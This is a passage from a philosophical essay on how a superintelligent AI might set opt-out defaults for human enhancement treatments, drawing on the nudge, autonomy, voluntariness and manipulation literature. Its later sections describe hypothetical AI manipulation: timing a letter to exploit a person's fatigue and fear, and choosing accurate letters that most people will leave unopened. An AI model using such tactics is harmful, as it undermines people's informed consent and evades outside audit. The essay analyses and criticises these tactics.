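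In *Better Living Through Chemistry?* (2014), Robert Sparrow objects on political grounds to using drugs to improve people's morals. A teacher who argues with a pupil about justice treats her as someone who can disagree and might be right, whereas someone who gives her a drug to improve her has already decided whose morality is correct. If the treatment were compulsory, she also couldn't refuse it.

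The analogy with vaccination also fails because of how many people the treatment would have to work on. A vaccine programme can stop an outbreak even if a few percent of people are unprotected, as long as enough others are immune. But if a single malicious person can kill millions, raising the average level of kindness isn't enough. The treatment would have to work on nearly everybody, including people with the rare psychological traits that made them dangerous in the first place. Persson and Savulescu could reply that having fewer dangerous people is still an improvement. That is true, but compulsion is a lot to impose for an uncertain reduction in risk.

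Even if their argument succeeded for moral enhancement, it would count against making the edit the default. Their second premise is that people who become cleverer without better motives are more dangerous. An AI that accepted this premise would make it harder for people to choose better reasoning, and let everyone else refuse it in a moment.

### Making refusal hard for a person's own good

A choice architect might instead argue that friction protects the person who wants to refuse. If the aim is to make people better off by their own standards, this argument works only if she is making a mistake. She might misunderstand the treatment, turn it down in a bad mood, or give too much weight to an unpleasant afternoon at the clinic and too little to the decades that follow.

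Colin Camerer and his co-authors set out a test for such cases in *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003). They favour "asymmetric paternalism", meaning rules that help people who are making a mistake and place very little burden on everyone else. One of their examples is a cooling-off period, which lets a customer cancel a purchase she made under pressure from a salesman. A customer who really wanted the goods only has to wait a few days.

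A difficult opt-out form is much worse at separating mistakes from sound decisions. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the form stopped 450 whose objection to the tablet was mild but not mistaken. Friction also tends to stop people who have little time or education. Deshpande and Li (2019) found that when American Social Security offices closed, and people nearby had to travel further or wait longer to apply for disability benefits, the number of recipients in the area fell by 16 percent. The falls were particularly large among people with little education and low earnings. Opting out of a treatment is a different task from claiming a benefit, but there is no reason to expect paperwork to be better at stopping only the people who are making a mistake.

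There are less burdensome ways to correct mistakes than making it hard to opt out. If a man refuses the ageing treatment because he thinks it would make him infertile, the AI can tell him that it won't. If he refuses because he hates needles, it can offer a pill. Delaying treatment does permanent damage, so a yearly reminder would also be reasonable. A ten-page form would delay his refusal without correcting his beliefs.

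### Four tests for an opt-out

If neither harm to others nor the chooser's own mistakes can justify an obstructive form, an opt-out from enhancement should pass four tests.

1. **Refusing costs no more than requesting would.** Under an opt-out default, accepting takes no effort, so the right comparison is with what a person would have to do if she started without the treatment and wanted it.
2. **Nobody has to give a reason.** An official who can ask for reasons can also reject them, and people who explain themselves badly may have perfectly good ones.
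3. **Refusing one treatment costs a person no other service.** The clinic that offers the tablet must still set her broken leg. (Pressure from employers and neighbours is harder to rule out.)
4. **She can refuse at any time, as often as she likes.** Someone who accepted last year's tablet can decline this year's, and a refusal stands until she withdraws it.

To pass the first test, the architect should make refusing and requesting as easy as possible, as well as equally easy. In the example of 1,000 people, the two felt equally burdensome, but the default still decided what most people ended up with. If each had felt as bad as losing $50 instead of $250, 45 percent would have taken the tablet under either default, and they would have been exactly the people who wanted it.

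The permanent edit can't fully pass the fourth test. The AI could at most leave plenty of time before the clinic visit and check that the person knows the deadline for opting out.

| Test | Signed form | Counselling first | Medical reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing costs no more than accepting | Met, and refusing may cost less | Nearly met in Washington, breached in Michigan | Breached |
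| No reasons needed | Met only where any belief counts | Met only where any belief counts | Breached |
| No loss of other services | Mostly met, though schools may send exempt pupils home during an outbreak | Mostly met, with the same exception | Breached, because the child loses her school place |
| Open at any time | Mostly met | Mostly met, though it may take another session | Breached |

Most of the breaches are deliberate. Michigan wanted the errand to be a nuisance, and California meant to stop healthy children from attending school unvaccinated. Schools send exempt pupils home during an outbreak because that is when they are most likely to catch the disease and pass it on. These policies may be justified for measles, but the same reasons would not justify copying them for a memory tablet offered by an AI.

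A superintelligence could also pass all four tests and still keep people from opting out. It might know that one woman abandons any form that asks for her mother's maiden name, and that her brother never finishes anything he starts after nine in the evening. Inspecting the form would not reveal that the AI had used this knowledge. Sunstein recommends that institutions regularly conduct "sludge audits" of the burdens they impose. For an enhancement default, someone independent of the AI should count how many people begin to opt out and how many finish, and telephone those who gave up to ask what stopped them.

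## Does an opt-out stay a real option once most people accept?

An opt-out can stop being a real option even if the formal right to refuse never changes. Once most people accept a treatment, employers, shops and neighbours adjust to those who have had it, and refusing becomes more expensive. An AI that honoured every refusal of the permanent edit could therefore still leave people with little choice about having it. The AI could prevent much of this by paying for what refusers need, but some losses would be hard to make up for, such as no longer having friends who age at the same pace.

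### Formal and acceptable options

A person has a formal option to refuse if nobody stops her, but refusing is an acceptable option only if she can live reasonably well afterwards. Suppose a bookkeeper declines the default enhancement, and within ten years every firm in her town uses accounting methods that only enhanced people can follow. She was free to decline, but she can no longer do the work she trained for.

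The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thinks an autonomous life requires appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence (Davradou and Wood, 2000, *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*). He illustrates a lack of options with a man who has fallen into a pit. The man has food and water and nobody interferes with him, but he can choose only among trivial things.

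Raz considers a person's range of options adequate if it lets her exercise, over a lifetime, all the capacities that human beings have an innate drive to use, such as moving, sensing and imagining, and also lets her leave any of them undeveloped. Ruth's options easily meet this test, since unedited people can still hike, fall in love and read novels. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, thinks the test is too weak because it covers only what all human beings need. People also come to depend on particular options once they have built their lives around them. He calls these "vital options" and gives the example of a family farmer whom the market drives out of business. Ruth has been a bookkeeper for twenty years and could lose the life she chose if she refuses the edit, while a school-leaver who refuses might lose little.

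For Serena Olsaretti, another philosopher, whether a choice is voluntary depends on why the person made it. On the definition that Bornschein quotes, a choice is non-voluntary if the person makes it because she believes the alternatives are unacceptable. Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, retells Olsaretti's two examples. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. Nobody stops her from leaving, but she stays non-voluntarily because her only reason for staying is that she would die trying to leave. Wendy's city has a fence she can't get through, but she stays because she likes living there, so she stays voluntarily even though she isn't free to leave.

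Olsaretti's test, when applied to the edit, mainly concerns people who accept. If Ruth accepts because she would otherwise be destitute, her choice is non-voluntary, while her neighbour, who wanted the edit anyway, accepts voluntarily. If Ruth instead refuses and lives in poverty, her refusal is voluntary, but she bears a hardship that nobody should have asked of her.

Whether someone chooses voluntarily depends on their beliefs as well as the facts. Colburn imagines a bank manager who opens the safe because she thinks a robber's gun is loaded. She acts non-voluntarily even if the gun is empty. Similarly, a false rumour that unedited people can't find work could lead people to accept editing non-voluntarily, and a well-meaning AI would have to correct it.

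Colburn also counts an option as unacceptable only if it involves serious harm to the chooser. Having a far better alternative isn't enough to make it unacceptable. If edited people led marvellous lives while Ruth kept her job and her friends, she would still have an acceptable alternative to the edit, even if refusing it were foolish. On this view, the AI need not make people who refuse as well off as everyone else, but it must stop their lives from becoming seriously bad.

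Olsaretti, in a reply also called *The Concept of Voluntariness*, accepts Colburn's point about beliefs but thinks moral considerations can affect voluntariness too. Suppose Ruth refuses the edit only because she promised her dying husband that she would refuse it. Colburn would call her refusal voluntary, but it may not be if the promise can make the edit unacceptable. Olsaretti holds that people are responsible for certain losses from their choices only if they made those choices voluntarily. If Ruth's refusal wasn't voluntary, the AI would therefore have a stronger reason to make up her lost earnings.

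G. A. Cohen took a similar view of force when he argued that capitalism forces workers to sell their labour. He held that a person is forced to do something if she has no reasonable or acceptable alternative. He also imagined ten people in a locked room with a key that will let only one of them out. Any one of them can leave as long as the others don't try. Ruth's town might likewise have five jobs for unedited bookkeepers and two hundred people who want them. The AI could then point to five refusers who were doing well, but the other 195 could not have joined them.

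Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable* objects that in Olsaretti's scheme people are forced without anyone forcing them. Olsaretti compares a man who hands over his money at gunpoint with a worker who takes a job at any wage to avoid severe hardship. Nobody threatens the worker, which matters for deciding whom to blame but not for deciding whether the worker was willing. Wall similarly argues that losing an option can damage a person's autonomy whether other people or natural events took it away, though he thinks unjustified interference does some extra harm, especially when it comes from someone close, such as a spouse or employer. With an enhancement default, the superintelligence can be held responsible, because it would have foreseen what high uptake would do to Ruth's trade when it chose the default.

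### How acceptance makes refusal more expensive

Competition is the most obvious source of pressure to accept. If nine of ten applicants for a post have had the enhancement, the tenth will probably lose, although she might have done well against unenhanced rivals. Part of this competition benefits nobody, since only one person gets the post even if all ten are enhanced. A superintelligence might weaken the pressure by doing most of the demanding work itself, but people would still compete for elected office, places in orchestras and each other's affection.

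Designers also build for their typical customer. Contracts, tax forms and safety instructions could become harder for unedited people to follow, without anyone meaning to exclude them, because the people who test these documents find them easy. Smartphones have already had this effect. In November 2025 the airline Ryanair stopped accepting boarding passes printed at home. It said almost 80 percent of its passengers were already using digital ones. Passengers without a smartphone could still fly, but they had to check in online and collect a pass at the airport.

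Services for a shrinking minority also cost more per person. Many of the costs of running a cash machine network stay the same however few people use it. In Britain, cash fell from about half of all payments in 2013 to about a tenth in 2024, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade association. Since September 2024 the financial regulator has required large banks to fill serious gaps in local access to cash, but the rule did not require shops to accept it. In 2025 the House of Commons Treasury Committee warned that the government might eventually have to make them do so. If most people took the ageing treatment, specialists in the diseases of old age could also become scarce.

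Refusers may also face blame. Today, if a surgeon leaves a swab inside a patient, people may call it human error. If she had declined the memory tablet, the patient's family might say that she chose to be forgetful. This kind of pressure can exist without any law. Paula Casal (2013), drawing on Raz, criticises Cohen's proposal that a shared sense of duty should lead people into socially useful jobs they would rather not take. She argues that it would threaten their autonomy in choosing an occupation, even though they would be legally free to refuse.

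### A model of the feedback

A simple model shows how these pressures can build on each other. Suppose staying unedited is worth v units to a person, and v is spread evenly across the population from 0 to 100. A person who refuses the edit loses 10 units from filling in the form and going without better reasoning, plus 80s units from social disadvantages, where s is the share of people who have had the edit. She refuses if v is greater than 10 + 80s.

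Without the social cost, only people with v below 10 accept, so uptake is 10 percent. With it, uptake settles where the share of people who accept equals the share that produced the cost they face:

s = (10 + 80s) / 100, so s = 0.5

At 50 percent uptake, refusing carries a burden of 50 units, 40 of them social. Four people in ten have a v between 10 and 50. They would have refused if they had faced only the original burden of 10 units, but they accept because others have.

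Adding 10 units of friction, perhaps by requiring a counselling session before anyone can refuse, would raise uptake from 10 to 20 percent if there were no social pressure. With social pressure, the equation becomes s = (20 + 80s) / 100, which gives s = 1, so everyone has the edit. Every ten extra people who accept put enough pressure on the rest to bring in another eight, who bring in 6.4 more, and so on, for a total of five times the original ten. The table shows what happens if people respond each year to the previous year's uptake.

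| Year | No social cost | With social cost | Social cost and 10 more units of friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 18% | 36% |
| 3 | 10% | 24% | 49% |
| 5 | 10% | 34% | 67% |
| 10 | 10% | 45% | 89% |
| Eventually | 10% | 50% | 100% |

A trial in the first year would underestimate the effect of the counselling rule, because only ten more people per hundred would accept the edit by then, and another forty would follow over the next couple of decades.

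The results depend heavily on invented numbers, and real preferences are unlikely to be evenly spread. Suppose everyone valued staying unedited at 50. The disadvantage of refusing would be only 10 while nobody had the edit, so nobody would accept, but it would rise to 90 once everyone else had it, so a newcomer would accept too. Uptake could then stay at zero or at 100 percent depending on where it started, and an opt-out default might determine which.

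The model also leaves out people who would refuse however hard refusing became. Suppose they make up 5 percent of the population and everyone else stays the same. With the extra friction, uptake stops at 79 percent instead of 100. For every person who would never have accepted, about three others also stay unedited, because refusing doesn't become as hard.

The model also leaves out the possibility that the social cost rises unevenly. Firms might keep making simple tax software until only a few percent of people needed it, and then all stop within a year. The model also has no threshold for how many units of cost make refusal unacceptable in Colburn's sense. Some of the 40 percent who change their minds may be responding to a minor nuisance, which wouldn't make their choice non-voluntary.

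### Having to justify growing old

People may face pressure as soon as a treatment is offered, before anyone has accepted it. Velleman (1992) uses this idea in *Against the Right to Die* to oppose giving patients a right to euthanasia, although he thinks some people are morally entitled to help in dying. He argues that even if patients never made mistakes about whether to die, the right would harm some who don't use it.

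He compares the right to a dinner invitation. A guest who would rather stay at home can decline, but she can no longer simply be absent, as she is on other evenings. She has to turn her host down, and she might prefer a dull dinner to that. (The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has also argued that new options can harm people.) Velleman thinks a right to die would change survival in a similar way:

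1. At present a sick man stays alive by default, and nobody thinks of this as his choice.
2. If he can ask for euthanasia, others will see his survival as something he has chosen.
3. They may then expect him to justify it.
4. He will find this hard, because many people think little of a dependent life and his relatives bear the cost of his care.
5. If he can't justify it, he may lose their respect, and their company may be most of what he has left.
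6. He may therefore be right to choose death, even though he would have been best off without the option.

His relatives don't have to say anything, because he will guess what they think. A later version of *Against the Right to Die* adds a comparison with duelling. In a society obsessed with honour, a man who declines a challenge loses face, so he may have good reason to fight. If the authorities can remove the option of duelling, they also remove that reason.

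Velleman fears that the option of euthanasia would make staying alive a choice people have to justify. The ageing treatment could do the same to growing old. Nobody now asks a woman of eighty why she has aged. Once she could have avoided it, her daughter might ask why she is choosing to leave her grandchildren, and her neighbours might ask why they should pay for her new hip.

The default affects who has to answer such questions. Under opt-in, a woman can grow old without ever deciding to, and others may assume she just put off the treatment. Under opt-out, almost everyone who ages has refused treatment in writing. But opt-out protects people who have the treatment, because they can reach 200 without having asked to. Under opt-in, they would have requested the extra years and might have to defend that choice in a crowded world.

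*Making Suicide an Option* (2009), a post on the blog *Philosophy, et cetera*, gives one reason to doubt Velleman. People take survival so much for granted that they might continue to do so even if euthanasia were legal. This is plausible if few people choose to die. The argument is less reassuring about the ageing treatment, because if most people accepted it, growing old would become unusual and noticeable.

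The post's author also observes that Velleman's argument seems to depend on most people rejecting it. If everyone agreed that a dependent life was worth living, the sick man would have nothing to fear. But the author adds in the comments that even someone who thinks the man ought to be willing to die may regret it if he dies because he felt pressured. Similarly, a daughter who thinks her mother is wrong to refuse treatment for ageing may still not want her to accept it out of shame.

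Colburn (2019), in *The option of assisted dying is good for you*, argues that an option can benefit people who never take it. He discusses the columnist Melanie Reid, who has been substantially paralysed since 2010. She wrote that she considers suicide most mornings and chooses to live, and that knowing she has a choice is a great comfort. Colburn says that without that choice she would be trapped, and would not be continuing to live voluntarily. By this reasoning, the ageing treatment would make growing old voluntary for the first time, and being able to stop it would keep people from feeling trapped in a very long life.

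Colburn is right that options can comfort people, but Reid's case doesn't answer Velleman's worry. She wrote that she chooses to live for the people who love her, so she presumably doesn't have to defend that choice to them. Velleman worries about a patient whose family might prefer that the patient choose to die. Both kinds of people surely exist, and neither argument shows which is more common. In *'Alive by default'*, Symons and Chua (2020) examine criticisms and defences of Velleman's argument and conclude that judging the harms of legal euthanasia will require more research on these burdens.

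Even if Velleman is right, the AI should not withhold the ageing treatment to spare refusers from having to explain themselves, because people who wanted it would die. It also should not remove the choice by treating everyone. Velleman himself notes that the right to refuse medical treatment gives some patients the option of dying, which could burden them in the same way. He thinks society must tolerate this harm, because people are entitled not to be "drugged, punctured, or irradiated against their wills". That entitlement also protects people who refuse the ageing treatment.

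### Protecting people who refuse

The AI could begin by guaranteeing the services that refusers need, such as clinics for the diseases of old age, courses taught at a pace unedited people can follow, and versions of every contract and tax form that Ruth can understand. In the model, measures that halved the social cost would reduce uptake from 50 percent to about 17 percent. With the extra friction, uptake would then rise to 33 percent instead of 100. But such a guarantee can be too narrow. Britain's rules on cash are an example, because a right to withdraw banknotes is of little use if shops won't take them. The AI would likewise have to make sure that the tax office accepts the simplified form.

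The expense of such services often gives governments a respectable reason to let them lapse. Wall distinguishes having an interest in an option from having a claim to it. His farmer has a strong interest in continuing to farm, but he has a claim on other people only if that interest is weighty enough to justify the burden on them. A superintelligence could make many of these burdens trivial. If it can run a clinic for six elderly patients without taking a doctor away from anyone else, those patients have a claim to the clinic that they might not have had against a human health service. The AI might also give Ruth an assistant that explained the new accounting methods as she worked, so that she could keep her job.

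Anti-discrimination rules could stop a landlord from turning away unedited tenants or an employer from demanding the edit for a job that doesn't need it. They would do less for Ruth if edited bookkeepers were better at the work, because an employer who tests every applicant and hires the best isn't treating her unfairly in the usual sense. The law could require employers to make adjustments for unedited staff, as many countries do for disabled staff, but few patients would want a hospital to make large allowances for an unedited surgeon. An income that didn't depend on having a job would protect Ruth from destitution, but not from losing her career.

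Confidentiality could reduce blame. If the AI kept secret who had refused the tablet or the edit, and barred employers from asking, many refusers could avoid explaining themselves. This would not work for the ageing treatment, because anyone can see who has grown old.

People who refuse could also live together, as the Old Order Amish do in the United States. In a community where most people were unedited, schools, shops and employers would have reason to cater for them. Judging by the model, such communities might also help outsiders, because a group that will never accept makes refusing less of a disadvantage for everyone. Children are the main difficulty. In 1972 the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, and Wall thinks the Amish probably don't offer their members enough options for autonomy. A protected community should therefore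 have to let its children learn about the treatments and leave if they want to. Joining such a community would also be a poor remedy for Ruth if she had to leave her home and friends.

Refusing the ageing treatment when most people accept it creates a loss that even a very rich AI would struggle to make up for. A man who refuses at forty may reach eighty while his friends are still biologically forty. He would be frail, and they could expect to outlive him. The AI could pay for his care, but it could introduce him to others who were growing old only if enough people had refused.

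## Is setting a default manipulation?

A fixed default that people know about and can easily refuse is usually not manipulation, though philosophers define manipulation in several ways and some definitions are stricter than others. A default that an AI adjusts to each person's weaknesses is manipulation on almost any of them. The charge against defaults in general rests on three premises:

1. Defaults work by bypassing deliberation.
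2. Anyone who influences people for her own ends by bypassing their deliberation is manipulating them.
3. Manipulation wrongs people even when they benefit from it.

If all three are true, an AI that made the memory tablet the default would wrong the people who took it, no matter how much they enjoyed their better memories. The AI's "own ends" include improving people's lives, so they need not be selfish.

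### Do defaults bypass deliberation?

A post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog illustrates the charge of manipulation with two ways of getting a friend to save for retirement. You could show her how compound interest works, or you could change the default on her pension form and rely on her leaving it alone. Only the first seems to give her a reason. According to an article in The Philosophers' Magazine, this matters to critics because they think the ability to reason is what is distinctive about people, so the most respectful way to influence someone is to offer her an argument. Sunstein (2024) accepts part of the description, saying that some nudges inform people or make a choice easier, while others work through inertia and procrastination.

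In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), the philosopher Neil Levy rejects the first premise. He argues that people treat a default as an implicit recommendation, and that a recommendation is a reason to choose an option. He cites an experiment in which researchers described a patient to lung specialists and asked whether to order a CT scan. Only 54 percent of the doctors ordered one, but when the researchers added that someone had already ordered the scan, 71 percent left the order in place. The researchers blamed an irrational bias, because the patient's symptoms were the same in both versions. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the patient needs.

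People also follow defaults more when they are tired or busy. Levy thinks this too can be sensible, though it might suggest that defaults exploit mental laziness. In his view, people should rely more on advice when they are less able to work something out for themselves. But a bad default gives people a bad reason, and he thinks it damages their autonomy as a bad argument does.

Levy is right about people who notice a default and take it as advice, but people also keep defaults because changing them takes effort or because they aren't paying attention. A woman who never opened the letter about the tablet hasn't received a recommendation. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, observes that nudges working this way correct flawed decisions by using the same mental mechanisms that cause the flaws. Automatic enrolment, for example, keeps people in a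 pension because they put off leaving, just as they had put off joining. The first premise is therefore true of only some of the people who are sent the letter.

### Advice that nobody can check

Levy's reply depends on how people judge the source of a recommendation. In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, he argues that the mental mechanisms for weighing testimony by its source are very plausibly part of rationality. According to a BMJ blog post on his argument, people consider, for example, whether the source stands to gain from persuading them and whether it wishes them well. An employee can ask these questions about her employer and show the pension terms to an accountant. But no doctor could check a superintelligence's judgement that an ageing treatment would suit her.

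It can still be reasonable to follow advice that one can't check. Most patients can't check what a pharmacist tells them, but they know that pharmacists have to qualify and that other pharmacists would notice serious mistakes. A superintelligence without a rival has no peers who would notice its serious mistakes. If its earlier treatments worked as it predicted, that would be good evidence of its competence. It would be weaker evidence that the AI cares about the same things people do, especially since an AI that didn't could probably hide it.

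How much this matters depends on why people follow the recommendation. *Nudging to donate organs* describes two possibilities. Some people have no settled preference about donation and let the policy-maker's apparent advice decide for them. Others do have a preference, which is for whatever they think the policy-maker recommends. When an AI sets the default, people in the second group get what they want, but they have in effect handed the decision to the AI, and whether that is a problem depends on whether they are right to trust it.

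A default is also a vague way to give advice. The woman can't tell whether the AI recommends the tablet to her in particular or to most people, or merely finds opt-out easier to administer. The AI could tell her what it recommends and why, and it could do that just as well under opt-in. Levy has shown that a default can give people a reason, but a choice architect can give them that reason without setting a default.

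Levy has also defended "nudges to reason", which aim to make people more receptive to evidence. Geoff Keeling objected that Levy had not shown that these nudges respect autonomy. In *Nudges to reason*, Levy (2017) replied that Keeling had shown at most that they may threaten autonomy when used in certain ways and circumstances, and that this was no cause for particular concern. A superintelligence makes this more concerning because it could create those circumstances whenever it chose.

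### Five definitions of manipulation

Suppose the AI sends everyone the same letter about the yearly tablet. The letter is accurate and explains that clinic staff will give the reader a tablet at her next visit unless she ticks a box. The AI chose opt-out because it expects many people to put the letter aside and thinks the tablet will do them good. It doesn't tell them why it chose opt-out.

If manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, as the second premise says, then the AI manipulates the people who put the letter aside, but not those who read it and take the AI's advice. This definition is too broad. A doctor who speaks slowly and calmly to a frightened patient influences her without giving her an argument, but he is helping her to think, and few people would call him manipulative.

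Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Whether the letter fits this definition depends on which facts must be apparent to the reader. *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* (De Marco and Douglas, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of fact about a nudge. For the tablet, they are that it is the default, that being the default makes people more likely to take it, and that the AI made it the default for that reason. The letter reveals only the first. But Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum count an influence as hidden only if people couldn't easily become aware of it, and a reasonably alert reader could guess the other two facts.

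**Inducing a mistake.** Robert Noggle holds that a manipulator tries to get someone to make a mistake, such as believing something false, feeling an unwarranted emotion or paying too much attention to something unimportant. The AI would manipulate people if it worded the letter to make the tablet sound compulsory. An accurate letter is a borderline case, because the AI takes advantage of people's forgetfulness but doesn't cause it.

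Michael Klenk (2022) thinks manipulators are careless about whether their methods help people see the reasons for and against a choice. This definition counts most strongly against the AI, because it chose opt-out for its effect on uptake. If it had chosen opt-out to tell people what it recommended, the same letter might not be manipulative.

Sunstein (2016) calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice. The word "sufficiently" leaves a lot to judgement. According to a Jotwell review of one of his books, Sunstein doubts that most nudges are manipulative by his definition.

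| Definition | Does the AI manipulate people with the letter? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Only those who ignore it | Whether people read the letter |
| Hidden influence | Probably not | How easily people could guess the AI's method |
| Inducing a mistake | Probably not | Misleading wording |
| Carelessness about reasons | Yes | The AI's motive for choosing opt-out |
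| Too little appeal to reflection | Probably not | How much the letter encourages people to think |

Klenk's definition best explains why the letter seems slightly suspicious even though everything in it is true. It also makes manipulation very hard to detect, because two AIs could send identical letters and only one would be manipulating the recipient. An outsider can more easily look for hidden influence, but someone who openly plays on another person's guilt can surely manipulate her too.

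### How easy is a default to resist?

Defenders of defaults often answer that people can simply refuse. In Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, this becomes a precise condition: a nudge must leave people able to act otherwise easily if they want to. On his account, as De Marco and Douglas set it out, a person can easily resist an influence if:

1. she is capable of noticing the pressure on her;
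2. she is capable of holding back the response it triggers; and
3. nothing in her situation makes it much harder to do either.

Hausman and Welch (2010) and T. M. Wilkinson (2013) doubt that many nudges are so easy to resist. Wilkinson thinks manipulators intentionally influence people by methods that pervert their choices. An influence that distorts someone's judgement may also stop her from wanting to opt out, so an opt-out box on a form doesn't prove that she was free of that influence. In *Thinking harder about nudges*, a commentary on Saghai's article, Wilkinson also says that Thaler and Sunstein's account of how nudging relates to freedom is flawed.

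De Marco and Douglas think people can easily resist pressure they haven't noticed. They imagine a company whose chief executive secretly has the cafeteria put expensive, unhealthy snacks at eye level. Jacob has avoided junk food for years, so he chooses something healthier. His colleague Liliana is tempted, but reminds herself why she is on a diet and moves on. Neither suspects the chief executive, but it seems odd to deny that they resisted the nudge. Likewise, a person can refuse the tablet without knowing how defaults influence people. But she does need to know that she will get the tablet if she does nothing. Jacob could see the snacks, whereas someone who hasn't opened her letter can't tick the box in it to refuse.

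Jacob and Liliana also know what they want to eat. Saghai (2013), replying to his critics, describes part of self-control as detecting a conflict between one's goals and behaviour. Someone who has never thought about improving her memory has no goal that taking the tablet could conflict with, so she has no conflict to detect. The opt-out would therefore protect undecided people least.

A default doesn't necessarily control everyone who keeps it, and high uptake alone can't show whether it was hard to resist. Almost everybody takes an umbrella when heavy rain is forecast, but a person who would rather get wet can still leave hers at home.

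### Can manipulation wrong someone who benefits?

*Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes a thought experiment by Hausman and Welch in which subliminal messages work. The government has television stations flash "Brush your teeth!" too briefly for viewers to notice. The viewers end up with better teeth, and nobody has threatened them. Hausman and Welch still think this may threaten liberty more than a seat-belt law does, because a driver who buckles up to avoid a fine still chooses, though from fewer options, while the television viewer has lost some control over his own thinking.

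They accept some choice architecture. They say that if some influence on people's choices is unavoidable, then shaping those choices must be permissible. They don't object to cooling-off periods or mandated choice, which counteract common errors without pushing people towards any particular option. They also ask whether a nudge makes people's thinking worse than it would otherwise be. But even when chance would have influenced people just as strongly, they think a deliberate nudge imposes one agent's will on another.

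The third premise therefore seems right, though a large enough benefit can outweigh the wrong. Few people would blame a woman for tricking her drunk friend into handing over his car keys, because she has no time to reason with him and he might kill someone. An AI that has time to talk to people about a treatment doesn't have that excuse.

### Can a nudged patient consent?

Suppose a nurse at the clinic asks each patient whether she wants the tablet, instead of treating silence as permission, and most say yes partly because taking it is the default. Whether those answers count as consent is a separate question from whether the AI manipulated anyone.

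De Marco and Douglas describe a clinical case in which a medical team secretly exploits a patient's bias. Betty has early cervical cancer, which surgery would almost certainly cure. She refuses the operation because she feels well and, out of racial prejudice, distrusts her black doctor. The team knows she will believe nearly anything a white man from her religious community tells her. They find a nurse who fits that description and ask him only to tell her to take the medical evidence seriously. Betty looks at the evidence properly, realises her mistake and agrees to surgery.

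The team's influence was hidden, hard to resist and aimed at a prejudice, yet Betty's consent seems valid because she agreed based on the evidence. If she had agreed only because she thought the nurse wanted her to, her consent would be doubtful.

A companion case has the opposite features. Alan tells the public that people have a duty to volunteer for medical trials, but has never joined one. A researcher with a grudge arranges to appear on the same live television programme and asks Alan to enrol in his trial. Alan sees what the researcher is doing and has enough experience of interviews to dodge the question, but he agrees. The influence is open and he can resist it, but the researcher has set a trap for him.

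Both cases come from a theory of medical consent under which a nudge invalidates consent if the doctor couldn't justify it to the patient. The justification must fit the doctor's duties to honour the patient's trust, let her pursue her own idea of a good life, and help her decide without taking control of the decision. On this theory, Betty's consent is valid but Alan's is not.

The verdict on Betty is more convincing than the one on Alan. The researcher clearly behaved badly, but Alan knew what was happening and could have said no, so one could reasonably think he consented anyway. Still, the cases illustrate a useful difference between nudging someone to consider the evidence and nudging them to say yes.

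In another example, a woman refuses a vaccine because she believes in conspiracies. Her doctor asks whether anti-vaccine propaganda might itself be a Russian or Chinese plot. If the question makes her realise that her way of thinking could support any conspiracy, and she then agrees to the vaccine, her consent counts under the theory. If she agrees because she believes the new conspiracy, and the doctor encourages that belief, her consent doesn't count, even though the vaccine protects her equally well in both cases. An AI that knew everyone's false beliefs would have many opportunities to influence people's decisions through them.

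For the tablet, this means the details of the clinic visit matter. If the default is an appointment at which a nurse explains the tablet and answers questions, it steers people towards the evidence, and a patient who then says yes has given good consent. If the patient arrives to find the tablet already set out with a glass of water, the arrangement steers her towards swallowing it, and some people would say yes mainly to avoid seeming awkward.

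### When the default adapts to each person

Karen Yeung (2017) uses the word "hypernudge" for choice architecture that software keeps adjusting as it collects data on each person. A hypernudge can change the timing, order and wording of the options in response to what someone just did, whereas a printed form looks the same to everyone. Susser (2019) calls such systems adaptive choice architectures. He thinks they are especially hard to notice because people using familiar technology pay attention to what they are doing with it, not to the technology itself.

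Suppose Tomas is inclined to refuse the tablet. The AI has learned that he never gets round to paperwork that arrives late in the evening, and that he worries about his memory after visiting his mother, who has dementia. So it sends his letter at ten o'clock on the night of a visit. As before, the letter is accurate and the opt-out box works.

The five definitions now lead to largely the same conclusion, that the AI is manipulating Tomas. It relies on him being too tired to deliberate, and he could hardly guess why the letter arrived when it did. It is trying to make him give his fear more weight than he otherwise would, probably more than it deserves. It chose the timing for its effect on him, without caring whether it helped him understand the choice, and it picked a moment when he was least able to reflect. Saghai's third condition also fails, because the AI has put Tomas in circumstances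 that make resisting harder.

People can also defend themselves more easily against a fixed default than against an adaptive one. If everyone receives the same letter, they can compare notes, journalists can test the form, and people learn that anyone who ignores it will be given the tablet. Ivanković (2019), in *The Liberal Politics of Behavioral Enhancement*, discusses an objection by the political scientist Henry Farrell that people find it harder to organise against a nudge than against a law, because they often don't know about the nudge. Adaptive defaults make organising even harder. Even if Tomas became suspicious, his neighbour's letter would have come at a different time with different wording, and they might never work out what they had in common.

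Disorganised people are still more likely than organised ones to be left with a fixed default, but the default isn't tailored to exploit each person's particular weakness.

Adaptation can help people too. The AI could write to Tomas in his first language, when he is rested, and answer the questions he is most likely to have. Sunstein (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, thinks AI "Choice Engines" could preserve people's autonomy while helping them overcome biases and a lack of information. But he warns that these engines could be deceptive or manipulative, and calls for legal safeguards.

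The difference is the AI's goal in adapting the letter. If the goal is to help Tomas understand the choice, the AI will keep an explanation that makes it clearer to him, even if it also makes him more likely to refuse. It will drop that explanation if the aim is to get him to take the tablet. Auditors could check for this by comparing the changes the AI kept with those it dropped, and by testing whether people who received adapted letters knew more about the tablet or only accepted it more often.

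A superintelligence could undermine even the case for a fixed default. It could choose, from thousands of accurate letters about the default, the one that most people would leave unopened, and send it to everyone. To avoid this, it would have to choose the letter that people understood best, and telephone anyone it knew wouldn't read it.

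## Does openness make a far smarter architect's defaults legitimate?

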